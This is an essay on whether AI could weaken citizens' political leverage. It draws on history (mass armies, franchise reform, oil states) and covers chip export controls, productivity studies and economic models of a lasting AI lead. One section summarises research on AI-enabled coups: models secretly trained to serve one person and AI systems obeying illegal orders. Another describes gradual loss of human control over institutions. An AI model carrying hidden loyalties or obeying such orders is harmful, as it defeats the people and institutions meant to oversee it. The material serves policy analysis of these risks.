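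A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that later writers badly damaged Tilly's thesis about Europe by turning it into a law for all times and places. That is a reason to be cautious about applying it to AI.

### Railways and mass armies

Technology has changed how many soldiers rulers need. Before railways, an army had to carry its supplies in wagons or take food from the land it crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures for thirteen great powers in their years at war.

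| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of population serving (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8 |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6 |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7 |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4 |

They date the change to 1859, when France became the first country to make serious use of railways in a war. From then on, great powers at war had about two million more men in their forces on average, and the share of the population serving was about two percentage points higher. They found no such jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the "nation in arms". After 1970, when missiles and other precision weapons let armies strike from a distance, the share fell to roughly its level before 1859. The fall is less certain than the rise, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

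The vote did not consistently spread with mass armies, which is evidence against the view that rulers shared power mainly because they needed soldiers. Some countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of the First World War. But Britain gave many workers the vote in 1867 and 1884 and had no conscription until 1916, while Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 and had no national parliament until 1906.

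The decline of mass armies is a better test of the argument about AI. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and most European countries later did the same. None of them took the vote away from the men they no longer needed as soldiers, and dozens of dictatorships became democracies over the next twenty years. This is good evidence that political rights can survive the loss of one kind of dependence, but these governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

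Rulers have used foreign soldiers in place of their own subjects before. Onorato and colleagues cite estimates that about half the soldiers of the Dutch Republic were foreigners, as were more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. The Dutch government still shared power with the merchants whose taxes and loans paid for the soldiers. AI may be different because it could both replace soldiers and earn the money that pays for the military.

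### The threat of revolution

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich gave poor people the vote, even though the poor would use it to tax them, because the rich feared a revolution and the poor would not have trusted a promise of money alone.

Suppose a poor family has an income of 50 a year. In a democracy it would have 60, because the government would tax the rich and share out the money. After a revolution it would have 57, because the fighting would destroy much of the country's wealth. The poor can revolt only in certain years, such as during a slump or after a lost war. If one year in five is like this, and the rich pay the extra 10 only in those years, the family can expect an average of about 52, so it does better to revolt while it can. Giving the poor the vote prevents a revolt, because it lets them go on taxing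 the rich after the danger has passed.

If the poor can revolt nine years in ten, the family can expect about 59 without the vote, so payments are enough to prevent a revolt. A constant threat can therefore produce less democracy than an occasional one. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest workers' movement in Europe, introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century but not a real democracy. If the poor can never revolt, the rich have no reason to give them money or votes.

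The main reforms in their four countries came at times of unrest.

| Country | Reform | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1832 | Electorate rises to 813,000, out of about 24 million people | The Swing Riots of 1830 |
| Britain, 1867 | Electorate rises from 1.4 to 2.5 million | A slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866 |
| France, 1848 | All men can vote | The revolution of February 1848 |
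| Sweden, 1918 | Full parliamentary government | An economic crisis, mass protests, and revolutions in Russia and Germany |
| Germany, 1919 | The democratic Weimar Republic | Military defeat and revolution |

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the British reform bill of 1832, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The poor gained from the later reforms. British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900.

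Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that politicians extended the vote to win elections. They conclude that both parties thought reform inevitable and were trying to limit the damage to themselves. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli did get the 1867 reform through Parliament after opposing a milder one, but it enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns and only 45 per cent in the counties, where his party was strongest, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson also doubt that the rich had simply come to believe in equality, because the ideas of Rousseau and Paine had circulated for decades before most of the reforms.

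Reform in a few countries may have followed unrest by coincidence, since nineteenth-century Europe was rarely free of unrest. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on Europe between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutions in other countries as a measure of the threat and found strong support for the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes, for example, that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all made democratic reforms after the French and German revolutions of 1848. This measure is useful because a government's own plans for reform are unlikely to cause a revolution abroad. But news of a revolution can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, so the test does not fully separate the two.

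Women's suffrage is the main exception. British women, about half the adult population, gained the vote in 1918 and 1928 without a serious threat of revolution, although some suffragettes had planted bombs. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this reform mostly to changed attitudes. Women's work during the First World War may also have helped, which would fit the idea that governments reward people they need.

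The first premise is therefore partly right. Rulers have often conceded power to people they needed or feared. But they have also conscripted and taxed people without giving them a say in government, and have shared power with people who could not force them to.

### Oil as a substitute for taxpayers

A government that can live on oil money needs its citizens' taxes less, so oil states offer a rough preview of a government that lives on income from AI. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Michael Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. The usual explanation is that the ruler can keep taxes low and buy support with jobs and contracts.

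Oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, so a simple comparison could be misleading. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals. The published version (2011), which used data going back to 1800, has the same conclusion.

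*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with at least $100 of oil income per person became democracies about as often as other dictatorships did. After 1980, dictatorships with less than $100 per person became democracies more than twice as often as those with at least $100, and five times as often as those with at least $500. The effect after 1980 also appeared when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time.

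They argue that oil began to help dictators stay in power only once the dictators controlled the income from it. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil produced in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

This explanation is plausible, and the result holds for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. But other things also changed in those years. When the Cold War ended, many dictatorships in eastern Europe and Africa lost their foreign backing and fell, while the United States went on protecting the oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf.

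The studies are about dictatorships that failed to become democracies, not democracies that collapsed. Norway was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is. If AI income works the same way, it should be more useful to existing autocrats than to elected leaders who want to become autocrats.

Oil states also differ in how they treat citizens whose work they do not need. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. The rulers still give citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, but little political power. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's family became very rich from oil while most people stayed poor. A ruler who does not need citizens' labour may still pay for their loyalty, but citizens cannot rely on being paid.

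### AI in place of workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, explicitly compares AI with oil. Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their most junior staff with AI first, then increasingly senior staff. They argue that once most income comes from AI, companies and governments will have little reason to invest in people's education, health or freedom. Like other writers, they cite Norway as evidence that good institutions can prevent this.

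In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a worst case, which he does not present as a forecast. When earlier machines took over heavy manual work, displaced workers could move to jobs that required more thought. If machines also think better than people do, there may be no better jobs to move to. Even a feudal lord had to maintain a working relationship with his peasants because he could not grow his own food, but the owner of enough robots would not need anyone.

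Carvalho describes a family that owns a car factory. Today it pays tax on its profits and wages, and more tax when it spends the rest on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. If it converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and run its house, it no longer sells or buys anything, so almost nothing is left to tax. A government could still tax the factory or the land, but only if it were strong enough to collect from the family.

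In a milder and more likely case, AI companies keep selling their services and governments lose income tax as people lose their jobs. Governments would then have to rely on taxes from these companies, and Carvalho expects the companies to demand influence over how the money is spent. This is much like the bargaining Tilly describes, except that the state would bargain with a few companies instead of millions of taxpayers.

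AI could also make people less dangerous to their rulers. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China buy more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helps them prevent further unrest. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right about why the rich extended the vote, this effect matters as much as the loss of jobs. Existing AI can already be used for surveillance, whereas replacing nearly all workers would require very capable robots. Until such robots exist, a strike by the electricians who maintain data centres could do a lot of damage.

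*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the owners of AI may not stay in charge. Companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans as workers, consumers, officials and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, each institution can drift away from what people want without anyone planning it. A company that keeps humans in charge of decisions may lose to one that does not, and a country that protects companies like the first may fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues fear that no one will be able to control AI, and that even shareholders and presidents might end up with no more real control than anyone else. Carvalho, like Drago and Laine, worries instead that a few people will gain too much from controlling it.

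### Seizing a state with AI

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI could remove the obstacle of soldiers refusing orders, because a small group would no longer need thousands of people to obey it.

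They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him, and the army and the civil service could then adopt those models. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design new weapons.

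A coup needs much less automation than Carvalho's scenario does. The plotters would have to replace only enough soldiers and officials to take control and keep it, so a coup could happen while the rest of the economy still depended on people. But taking over the government is easier than running the country, as Cortés found when he held Moctezuma captive and still had to flee the Aztec capital. If people still did most of the work, they could respond with a general strike, like the one that defeated a coup in Germany in 1920.

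Davidson and his co-authors recommend training military AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. These safeguards require rulers and companies to limit their own power in advance, which they are most likely to accept while they still don't know who would win.

### Laws, shared ownership and rival elites

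Political rights may outlast the conditions that produced them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that a government can't take back the vote once granted, because voters form parties that are hard to exclude. Pensioners do little paid work and could not win a revolution, which is much like the position pessimists fear AI will put everyone in. Yet the state pays pensioners large sums because they vote and because most people think they deserve the money. Younger people also have a reason to support pensions because they expect to grow old, but they might not have a similar reason to support people displaced by AI.

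Rights are less secure when they are new. In 1850 the French parliament took the vote away from 2.8 million men who had gained it after the revolution, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson note in *Theory of Political Transitions* that many military coups in Latin America were meant to reduce redistribution. Old democracies have a better record, but none has yet had a government that could do without most of its people.

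Spreading ownership of AI would give people an income that did not depend on their work. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed investment fund since 1982. If AI made the economy ten times larger, giving everyone their present income would take only a tenth of output, so even rather selfish owners might agree to it. But a dividend does not give people control. Carvalho describes an investor who buys 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 per cent of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those does the same with ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion, although other shareholders own about 70 per cent of that total. Citizens' shares would protect them politically only if the shares came with votes in the company and a state that enforced those votes.

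Carvalho's proposals include stricter competition policy, choosing some legislators by lot, and having other democracies develop their own AI systems. He concedes that citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite to get such measures adopted. Rival leaders often seek popular support, but between 1859 and 1865 the leaders of both main British parties worked together to keep the extension of the vote off Parliament's agenda. Rivals need ordinary people only while numbers help decide who wins, as in an election, a strike or a war between mass armies. Elections therefore become more important if AI reduces the value of people's labour and military service, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job.

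## Control of AI and its returns, 2022–2026

No government can yet run a country on AI alone, so the evidence from AI concerns much smaller gains than those Carvalho describes. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI models popular, on 30 November 2022. Four years later, a handful of American companies own the most capable models. Investors have put a great deal of money into these companies, but economists have so far found little effect from AI on national productivity, and Chinese competitors are only months behind.

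### What the models can do

The leading models of December 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In 2026, AI systems also solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

Progress has also sped up. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on this scale began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. Progress on that measure sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

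### Spending and productivity

The International Energy Agency put capital spending by five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise another 75 per cent in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). That would bring it to over $700 billion, roughly twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

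Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, has gained more than anyone from this spending. Its share price peaked in October 2026 at more than 1,300 per cent above its level when ChatGPT came out. The company has since lost over $2 trillion in market value. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so neither the rise nor the fall measures how much AI has done for the companies that buy the chips.

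The effects of generative AI are much less visible in national statistics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) quotes Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who said in March 2026 that American productivity growth had picked up several years earlier, before generative AI could have caused it. He added that "we haven't really started to see the effects" of generative AI.

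Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. In late 2025 Anthropic estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, or almost 20 per cent over a decade. The two forecasts use different measures of productivity, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Both start from the time AI saves on particular tasks and add up the savings across the economy. This method can overstate the gain if speeding up one task only leaves more work waiting for a slower one.

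Many firms have also barely started using AI. When the European Central Bank surveyed more than five thousand firms in late 2025, 27 per cent did not use AI, 33 per cent used it infrequently, and only 7 per cent used it significantly. The firms most often blamed a lack of AI skills, as Jeffrey Ding's theory would predict. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 per cent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top of its ranking. The United States came twenty-fourth despite leading in building models, though American companies can earn money from users anywhere.

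### Writing code and releasing software

Programmers adopted AI earlier than most workers, and their software records every change they make, so researchers can follow the effect of AI from one stage of the work to the next.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double output with AI within a year. The measure of output was pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. The average developer made 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

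The typical proposed change nearly doubled in length, which suggests that developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Each developer's output rose when they started using AI, but hardly at all when the company announced the target. Other things changed at the company during the same months. To account for this, He and colleagues compared developers who were using AI with those who were not in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output by 46 per cent, less than half the total increase. Even this is probably more than a typical firm would gain, because the company put no limit on what developers could spend on AI. The benefit was also much smaller in older parts of the code.

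Other programmers normally check a proposed change before it goes into the product. The company's number of changes to check tripled, while its number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which suggests that the new code was not obviously worse, but nobody measured whether customers got a better product.

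*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) came closer to measuring that. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one with a similarly active developer a year earlier. The AI tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone. The table shows developers' output after they adopted every kind of tool, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

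| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code but released only 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do between writing code and releasing software, such as checking the code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

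Suppose code and human checking contribute equally at one stage of production, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Doubling the code without adding checking would raise output by about 21 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent, because the amount of checking would limit output. The pump company Alder had the same problem when its researchers produced more designs than it could test.

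Even the extra releases may not have been worth much. Developers released more new apps on the main app stores from mid-2025, but judging by ratings and downloads, people did not spend more total time or attention on them. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them. These data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be greater.

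AI companies have the same difficulty in their own research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made their engineers about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other work and on computing power for experiments.

AI's effect on output could still grow, despite the gap between code and releases. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI had already begun to do the checking. If it can do this well, checking, a complement that now limits output, will no longer be scarce. Factory owners eventually removed a similar limit when they got rid of the shafts and belts that had held back the value of electric motors. But AI cannot remove every limit this way. Even if it writes and tests far more apps, people will still have limited time to use them.

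### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, because it was unusually good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, the company let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also planned to share more widely what these organisations learned, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

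*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) estimates that the model's jump in capability amounted to more than eight months of progress in two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The most restricted period therefore lasted about two months.

An intelligence agency with sole use of such a model, even for a few months, could have done a lot of spying with it, though it would still have had to choose targets, reach their networks and make sense of what it stole. The British had kept Ultra secret so that they could go on using it. Anthropic instead helped organisations repair their software, deliberately reducing what anyone, including someone who later stole the model, could gain from attacking them.

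Mythos Preview is weak evidence about how much military power an AI lead can bring, because its owner did not seek any. It is better evidence of a kind of political power, because a private company decided which organisations could protect themselves first. People would normally expect a government to make such a decision about national security.

### Chips, algorithms, model weights and staff

To keep rivals from matching its models, a company or government has to deny them something they need. Advanced chips are the easiest to restrict because only a few companies can make them.

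In 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. President Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025. He said Nvidia could sell its H200, no longer its best chip, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider export applications for such chips case by case.

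Chinese companies could also use chips they could not buy by renting them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A new rule closed this loophole on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The US government now treats remote access to large numbers of powerful chips as an export. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off affected customers.

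The rule will not recover the restricted Nvidia chips already in China. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of these chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is around a million chips if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

A million chips may be enough to train many excellent models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 32,000 chips can do 10²⁶ in three months, and a million could do about 30 such training runs at once.

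According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits rapid improvement in algorithms, the methods that developers use to train and run models. Models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. For example, by Anthropic's own figures, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. The difference came from later training, in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

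The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large groups of chips, because smaller, unmonitored groups might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models but not necessarily the largest, such as Mythos.

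Computing power still matters a great deal, and Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also called it an important foundation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Researchers need chips to test ideas, most of which fail, and companies need them to serve customers. A country with a million chips can train a strong model, but it can run far fewer copies than a country with ten million. Export controls therefore seem more likely to limit how much a rival can do with AI than to prevent it from having good models.

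Algorithms are harder to restrict than chips because a competitor only has to learn the idea. Anthropic therefore guards them closely. It let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy can preserve a lead, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge its size.

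Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can see how customers use a model and can cut off a customer's access. Other developers publish their weights, and nobody can then take them back. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. A customer whom an American company refuses to serve can therefore use a Chinese model that is nearly as good as the American one was earlier in the year.

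Staff can take algorithms with them when they leave, as Lancashire mechanics took their skills to France despite Parliament's ban. California, where the leading American AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. If the trend of the past ten years continues, top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028. The United States can therefore do little to keep China short of talent, although these counts do not identify which researchers know the methods behind the best models.

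### Companies and governments

Unlike the first atomic bombs, the most capable American models belong to private companies, which decide when to release them and choose most of their customers. The government has power over the companies through its laws, and over their foreign competitors through its control of chip exports.

American officials do not always agree about how to use that power. The Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over foreign sales of advanced chips. American companies also have conflicting interests, as British ones did over machinery exports. Nvidia earns money from selling chips abroad, while American AI companies benefit if their Chinese competitors have fewer of them. In December 2026 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling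 into China.

Other governments have some power over American companies too. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Union can do this because it is a large market, even though Europe has few leading models of its own.

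Neither the United States nor China controls everything it needs for AI. Nvidia's chips depend on minerals whose supply China dominates, and both governments have used export controls to pressure each other. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States, which matters because data centres use so much of it. American private investment in AI was nearly twelve times China's in 2024, but that comparison leaves out the large sums the Chinese government spends.

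*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as things a country can build up at home and an enemy can attack. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has already aimed drones at some data centres. They compare AI to air power, where a country that buys foreign aircraft depends on the seller for replacements and can lose access to any foreign airfields it uses.

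One proposal is to measure a country's power in AI by its total computing power and the number of advanced models it has. This would be a reasonable measure of capacity, but it rests on an untested assumption that AI will become an instrument of national power. Counting physicists and mathematicians in the same way would have made the Soviet Union look much stronger in computing than it was. The studies of programmers suggest that a country's results will also depend on how many people and organisations can use what the models produce.

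Airfields are a more useful comparison. Public opposition has led some American states to resist new data centres, and American companies are increasingly building them abroad as well. OpenAI and Microsoft are working with the Emirati company G42 to build a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi. The American companies bring models and expertise, the United Arab Emirates provides the site and has legal authority over it, and the American government can refuse to license the chips. The project needs all three, so any of them can interrupt it.

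## Economic models of whether a lead in AI would last

American companies lead in AI by only months, and how much such a lead matters depends on whether it shrinks or grows. Several researchers have built economic models of this. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own improvement and how quickly rivals can copy the leaders' advances.

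### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought asks whether one country could outgrow all the others. Today, if two countries both grow by 3 per cent a year, the one that starts with twice the output still has twice the output a century later. Davidson thinks this would change once AI and robots could do every kind of work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output to build still more, so growth would keep speeding up.

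He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. Under this equation a country's growth rate is k times its current output, so the bigger economy grows faster. If k is 0.02, a leader that starts with an output of 2 grows at first by 4 per cent a year, and a follower that starts with 1 grows by 2 per cent.

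| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 |

In year 25 the leader's output becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe a period before growth runs into some limit. Davidson's argument does not depend on infinite growth. If one economy is 50 per cent larger than another and both grow by 3 per cent a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up along the same path until output doubles every two years, the leader will still be 14 years ahead. Once both are growing at that rate, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large. Davidson thinks output could eventually double within weeks. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

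### Trade, chip machines and copying

This simple version leaves out trade. Countries that trade with one another grow more as a single economy would, so the comparison should be between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

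Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that point, and cites Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. In his notes, he takes the current ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which is 1 to 3, and multiplies the American side by eight. That gives 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent of world output. For China, which starts at 1 to 4, the same method gives two-thirds.

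The essay dates Britain's rise to the Industrial Revolution, but the eightfold figure in the notes covers 1500 to 1900. By Maddison's estimates, Britain's share of world output grew only from about 5 to 9 per cent between 1820 and 1870, so its output a little less than doubled relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative rise would give the United States about 39 per cent of world output, still less than half. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half, so an alliance of them would not need such a rise.

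An alliance might not hold together. If 51 of 100 equal parties join up and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson replies that a common ideology could hold a bloc of democracies together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

No country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to reinvent the machines of ASML, the Dutch company that supplies the equipment for printing the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would soon recover. It could therefore demand good terms by threatening to stop trading. But the example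 assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output. A country that lost access to an essential machine might lose far more than its trading partners, and could not then use the threat to get good terms.

Davidson worries most about how easily rivals could copy a leader's technology. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on a problem. Davidson thinks this graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. A rival that rents access to a leading model can train its own model on the answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Davidson thinks a government is most likely to make the costly effort to stop such sales if it is part of an American-led alliance against authoritarian countries, where the restrictions would extend today's controls on chips. He thinks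 a small group that had seized power in a coup might also stop them.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that controlled most of the rest would keep its advantage even after others copied its technology. Davidson is unsure whether the leader could take more than its share of the world economy, since other countries would have strong reasons to resist.

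He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which he finds unlikely but "strikingly plausible". Suppose the company owns $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of such capital, it would have to double its own every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year when AI first matches human workers. He later decided that the company might manage it if its AI had already improved itself a lot by then.

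The essay deliberately leaves out military force, but military force limits what a larger economy can achieve. The American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia, because Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country that outgrew the rest of the world would also need a way to disable or survive those weapons to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

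### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson's equation has no term for copying. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, models both the forces that widen a lead and those that close it. In this model, a decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until nothing the follower does can restore the balance in time to matter.

The model has a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs, and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap (Δx) measures how much more productive the leader's technology makes each worker, human or artificial. The deployment gap (Δz) measures how much more the leader has enlarged its workforce with AI. The hardware gap (Δh) covers chips, data centres and energy, and the capital gap (Δκ) covers other machines and buildings per person. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality.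 Together they determine the income gap:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader has the same amount of capital as the follower, but its technology is twice as good and AI has made its workforce three times as large as the follower's. The leader's income is then about 3.5 times the follower's (6 to the power of 0.7). Higher productivity makes new factories profitable, so investors build them, and once capital has caught up, the leader's income is six times the follower's. Capital catches up at once in the model's "fast capital" version and over years in the "slow capital" version.

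Six numbers largely determine whether a lead grows. Sytsma gives the following values for an illustrative case called the "stable gap".

| Symbol | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself | −0.15 |
| λz | How the deployment gap changes by itself | −0.15 |
| λh | How the hardware gap changes by itself | −0.15 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves technology | 0.2 |
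| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0.4 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.05 |

A negative λ means the gap closes by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. A positive λx means technology is self-reinforcing, as it would be if better AI designed still better AI.

A lead can grow even when λx is negative. If the leader has spare hardware, it grows when βρ is greater than λxλz. Here βρ is the strength of a loop in which companies learn from using AI, improve it, and so find more uses for it, and λxλz measures how quickly the two gaps close by themselves. In the stable-gap case, βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225, so the lead would grow.

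Hardware is scarce when the leader's advantage in deployment would exceed its advantage in chips and data centres. The leader then cannot use all the AI it wants until it earns the money for more hardware. With scarce hardware and fast capital, the lead grows if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). In the same case, βμ is 0.01 and the right side is −0.15 × −0.10, or 0.015, so the lead shrinks. A fourfold lead would take about 30 years to become a twofold one, so the gap looks stable over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates.

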